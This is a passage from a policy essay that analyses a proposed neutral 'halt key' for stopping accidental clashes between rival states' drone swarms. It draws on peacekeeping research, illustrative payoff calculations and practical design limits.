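Fortna tried to correct for this by accounting for other influences on peace, such as how the war ended and how often the two sides had fought before, but researchers can correct only for what they can measure. The bias can also run the other way. In later work on civil wars, Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, which makes them look less useful than they are. The first states to adopt a halt key would probably be pairs who feared an accident more than they feared each other, so even a long peace between them would be weak evidence of the key's effect.

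Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) examined 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only about 20 percent of civil wars ended through negotiation, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. Walter argues that a rebel army has to disarm as part of a settlement, and then has no protection if the government breaks its word. Negotiations succeeded when an outsider agreed to enforce the settlement and usually failed otherwise. However, outsiders may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold, which could explain part of this pattern.

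Walter's guarantor must be willing to use force, but the holder of a halt key might have no forces. It could order B's drones to stop firing, but it could not protect B if A attacked again. The Serbs in Croatia took back their weapons after the UN failed to protect them, much as Walter's theory would predict. However, A and B would give up less than a rebel army that disarms, because their drones could fire again when the halt ended.

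Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) raises doubts about whether rivals would believe a neutral party. In his mathematical model, two sides, A and B, bargain without knowing how determined the other is to fight, and a mediator can advise them. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will tell A that B is determined even when this is false, because A is then more likely to back down. A knows this and disregards the advice. A mediator who favors A would recommend a concession only if B really were determined, so A can believe that advice.

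If a duty officer tells A that B fired by accident, A has the same reason to doubt him as it would a neutral mediator, since he might say this just to stop the shooting. This is another argument for giving each rival a nominee on the custodian's panel. But the model covers only verbal assurances. A custodian that can show A the radar pictures doesn't have to rely only on its word, and an automatic halt doesn't require persuading anyone.

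None of these three works studied anything like a key. Peacekeepers influence armies over months, partly because anyone who attacks them loses support abroad, but a halt key has to work within seconds at the start of a new fight. The findings about zones and joint commissions probably apply best here, since A and B could set these up in peacetime and have people run them.

### What a false halt may cost

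Suppose a crisis in the strait has a 2 percent chance of leading to an accidental exchange in which A would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values. Its expected loss is 2 percent of 1,000, or 20. If the key prevents half of such exchanges, A gains 10.

A would lose 600 from a false halt, because its drones would be idle when it might need them. If the chance of a false halt during the crisis is *q*, the expected loss is 600 × *q*. A should refuse the key if this is more than 10, which happens when *q* is above about 1.7 percent. The table shows how much this limit changes when one or two of the invented numbers change.

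| Assumption | Gain from the key | Highest acceptable chance of a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 | 1.7% |
| A thinks the chance of an accidental exchange is only 0.2% | 1 | 0.17% |
| The order usually arrives late, so the key prevents one exchange in ten | 2 | 0.33% |
| A false halt is short and costs 60 | 10 | 16.7% |
| A false halt costs 60, but the key prevents only a quarter of exchanges | 5 | 8.3% |

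If the earlier illustrative risks of a false halt applied to each crisis, a single custodian (5 percent) would fail A's test. A panel of five would pass easily if its members were fully independent (0.1 percent), but would narrowly fail if they shared weaknesses (2.1 percent).

A government could not measure the risk this precisely. It would need about 180 crises in a row without a false halt to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one was below 1.7 percent, and no two rivals will have that many. Officials would have to rely on judgment, and an admiral who distrusts the custodian can always estimate the risk as above the limit.

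The figure of 600 is also an average over two very different kinds of event. A halt caused by a faulty sensor during a quiet period might do almost no harm. An enemy who had stolen the key would use it just before an attack, when a halt would do the most damage. Military planners are likely to think mainly about the second case.

B has to apply the same test, and its numbers may differ. Suppose the chance of a false halt is 1.5 percent. A has a large conventional navy, so it would lose only 200 in a false halt. Its expected loss is 3, which leaves it with a net gain of 7. B relies on its drones and would lose 1,000, so its expected loss is 15, which leaves it with a net loss of 5. B would refuse, even though the two states together would be better off by 2.

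A could offer B something worth 6, perhaps by keeping some of its warships out of the strait. Each side would then be better off by 1. But B would have to trust A to keep the ships away, which is the kind of promise B already doubted.

The key might also make governments less careful. If commanders expect the custodian to stop any accident, they may send their drones closer to the other side's ships. If this raised the chance of an accidental exchange from 2 to 4 percent and the key prevented half of those exchanges, A would face the same 2 percent risk as it did without the key, plus the risk of a false halt.

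### Why both might sign

The best argument for the key is that neither government wants an unintended war. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized this interest in 1971, when each promised to try to destroy its own stray missiles, although neither gave an outsider the means to do so. Xi Jinping said at the September summit that AI should always be "under human control". If he and other leaders mean this, they have a reason to want a way to stop a clash between machines.

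A custodian would also make it easier to stop fighting. A president who orders his drones to hold fire while the other side is still shooting may lose them, and may look weak at home. If he proposes a ceasefire instead, his rival may think he is losing. Under order 58, both swarms stop at 14:03:20 because the neutral custodian told them to, so neither government has to give way to the other.

A and B also would not have to trust each other completely. Somewhat more confidence may be enough, as Patell and Guest argue about preventive attacks. In the strait, B might wait five minutes if it thought, even without proof, that the first shot was probably an accident and that most of A's drones would stop.

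Fighters accept short pauses even where they cannot agree on peace, as with the "windows of silence" for repairs in eastern Ukraine. But the two sides consented to each pause in advance and could choose times when stopping put them at little disadvantage, whereas a halt key would stop them at times they had not chosen.

### Why the winning side might not stop

Patell and Guest call a commitment credible if the other side believes it will be kept. In game theory, this means keeping it must still be rational when the time comes. At the signing, neither state knows who would be ahead in a future clash, so both can see the halt as protection. But when the order to halt arrives, one of them may be thirty seconds from winning and have reason to ignore it.

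Invented payoffs show the difficulty. If both sides obey the order, neither gains or loses anything. If A ignores it while B obeys, A gains 100 and B loses 300. If both ignore it, each loses 200. A is better off ignoring the order whatever B does, because it gains 100 instead of nothing if B obeys and loses 200 instead of 300 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so both keep firing and each lose 200, although both would have been better off if both had stopped.

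To make stopping the better choice, the penalty for disobeying would have to exceed 100 if it were certain, and 200 if the custodian could prove who had disobeyed in only half of cases. The OSCE had difficulty naming whoever jammed its drones, which suggests that even half may be optimistic.

Fear for its reputation may not be enough to make a state keep the agreement. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. They also note that governments and their aims change. A president who signed the treaty in good faith might be succeeded by one who regards it as a trap. Patell and Guest are writing about a country with overwhelmingly powerful AI, which would be far more tempted to break its promise than a state in a skirmish at sea, but A would still feel some of that temptation whenever its swarm was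 ahead.

An automatic halt with a working lock on every trigger would remove part of the problem, because A's leaders could not decide at second forty to fight on. To keep fighting, they would have had to disable the locks weeks earlier, without knowing whether they would be winning or losing when a clash came. Both sides would therefore have little chance to cheat in an accidental clash.

A halt key would not help much against a planned attack, because the attacker knows in advance when the fighting will start and expects to be ahead. The attacker could remove its receivers the night before, or withdraw its consent, as Egypt did with UN peacekeepers in 1967. A halt key is therefore better suited to preventing an accident than to stopping aggression. But the other state may be unable to tell which it is facing, and it suffers if it guesses wrong.

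The key would also become a target. An attacker who stole it could disarm the other side, and one who couldn't steal it would want to prevent its use, perhaps by jamming the custodian's transmitter, threatening the duty officer's family or bombing the radar station. During the Bosnian war, Serb forces took UN personnel hostage to deter air strikes, even though the UN could only approve or refuse an attack. Custodians who could stop two fleets would be more valuable hostages. Few neutral governments would accept the job without a promise of protection, and whoever gave that promise might gain influence over the key.

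### Making a halt easier to accept

A and B could reduce these objections by limiting what any one halt can do. A five-minute automatic pause would do less harm than an open-ended one. As the table shows, A can tolerate ten times the risk if the loss from a false halt is 60 instead of 600. The short pause may also prevent fewer wars, since the swarms could resume when it ends. The side that was winning would have to consent to an extension or let the panel impose one, so the old temptation would return after five minutes instead of ninety seconds. But by then the presidents could have spoken, and officials would have had time to look at the radar pictures.

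The treaty could cover only drones inside the strait. A would then know that a stolen key could not disarm the forces guarding its capital. States are familiar with the idea of boundaries, since the December 2025 draft would have them keep autonomous weapons within "a defined perimeter". But the zone must be large enough to contain the fight. If A can fire into the strait from ten kilometers outside it, a halt would stop B's drones while A's missiles could still destroy them.

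Treating both sides identically may not affect them equally. Suppose state A has 300 drones in the zone, while state B has 100 drones and a battery of missiles on shore. A halt that covered only drones would stop all of A's weapons there but leave B with its missiles. The two sides would have to include the battery, or let A keep a comparable weapon outside the halt. Negotiating this could take years, because each side would try to exempt the weapons it was best at using. The two sides might start with the few types of weapons most likely to react to each other by mistake.

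The custodian could test the system in regular drills by sending genuine halt orders at random times, without warning either side, and checking whether the drones held fire. Fifty successes in a row would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 6 percent of halts would fail under the same conditions. A real enemy would also be jamming, so the failure rate in combat would be higher. Drills cannot show how likely a thief is to forge an order, but they would let both navies experience a halt and recover from it without losing a ship.

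An enemy might attack during a drill, so the custodian could halt only a tenth of each fleet at a time. If A suddenly refused to take part, B would learn that something was wrong and might have days of warning instead of seconds, though it might use that time to remove its own receivers.
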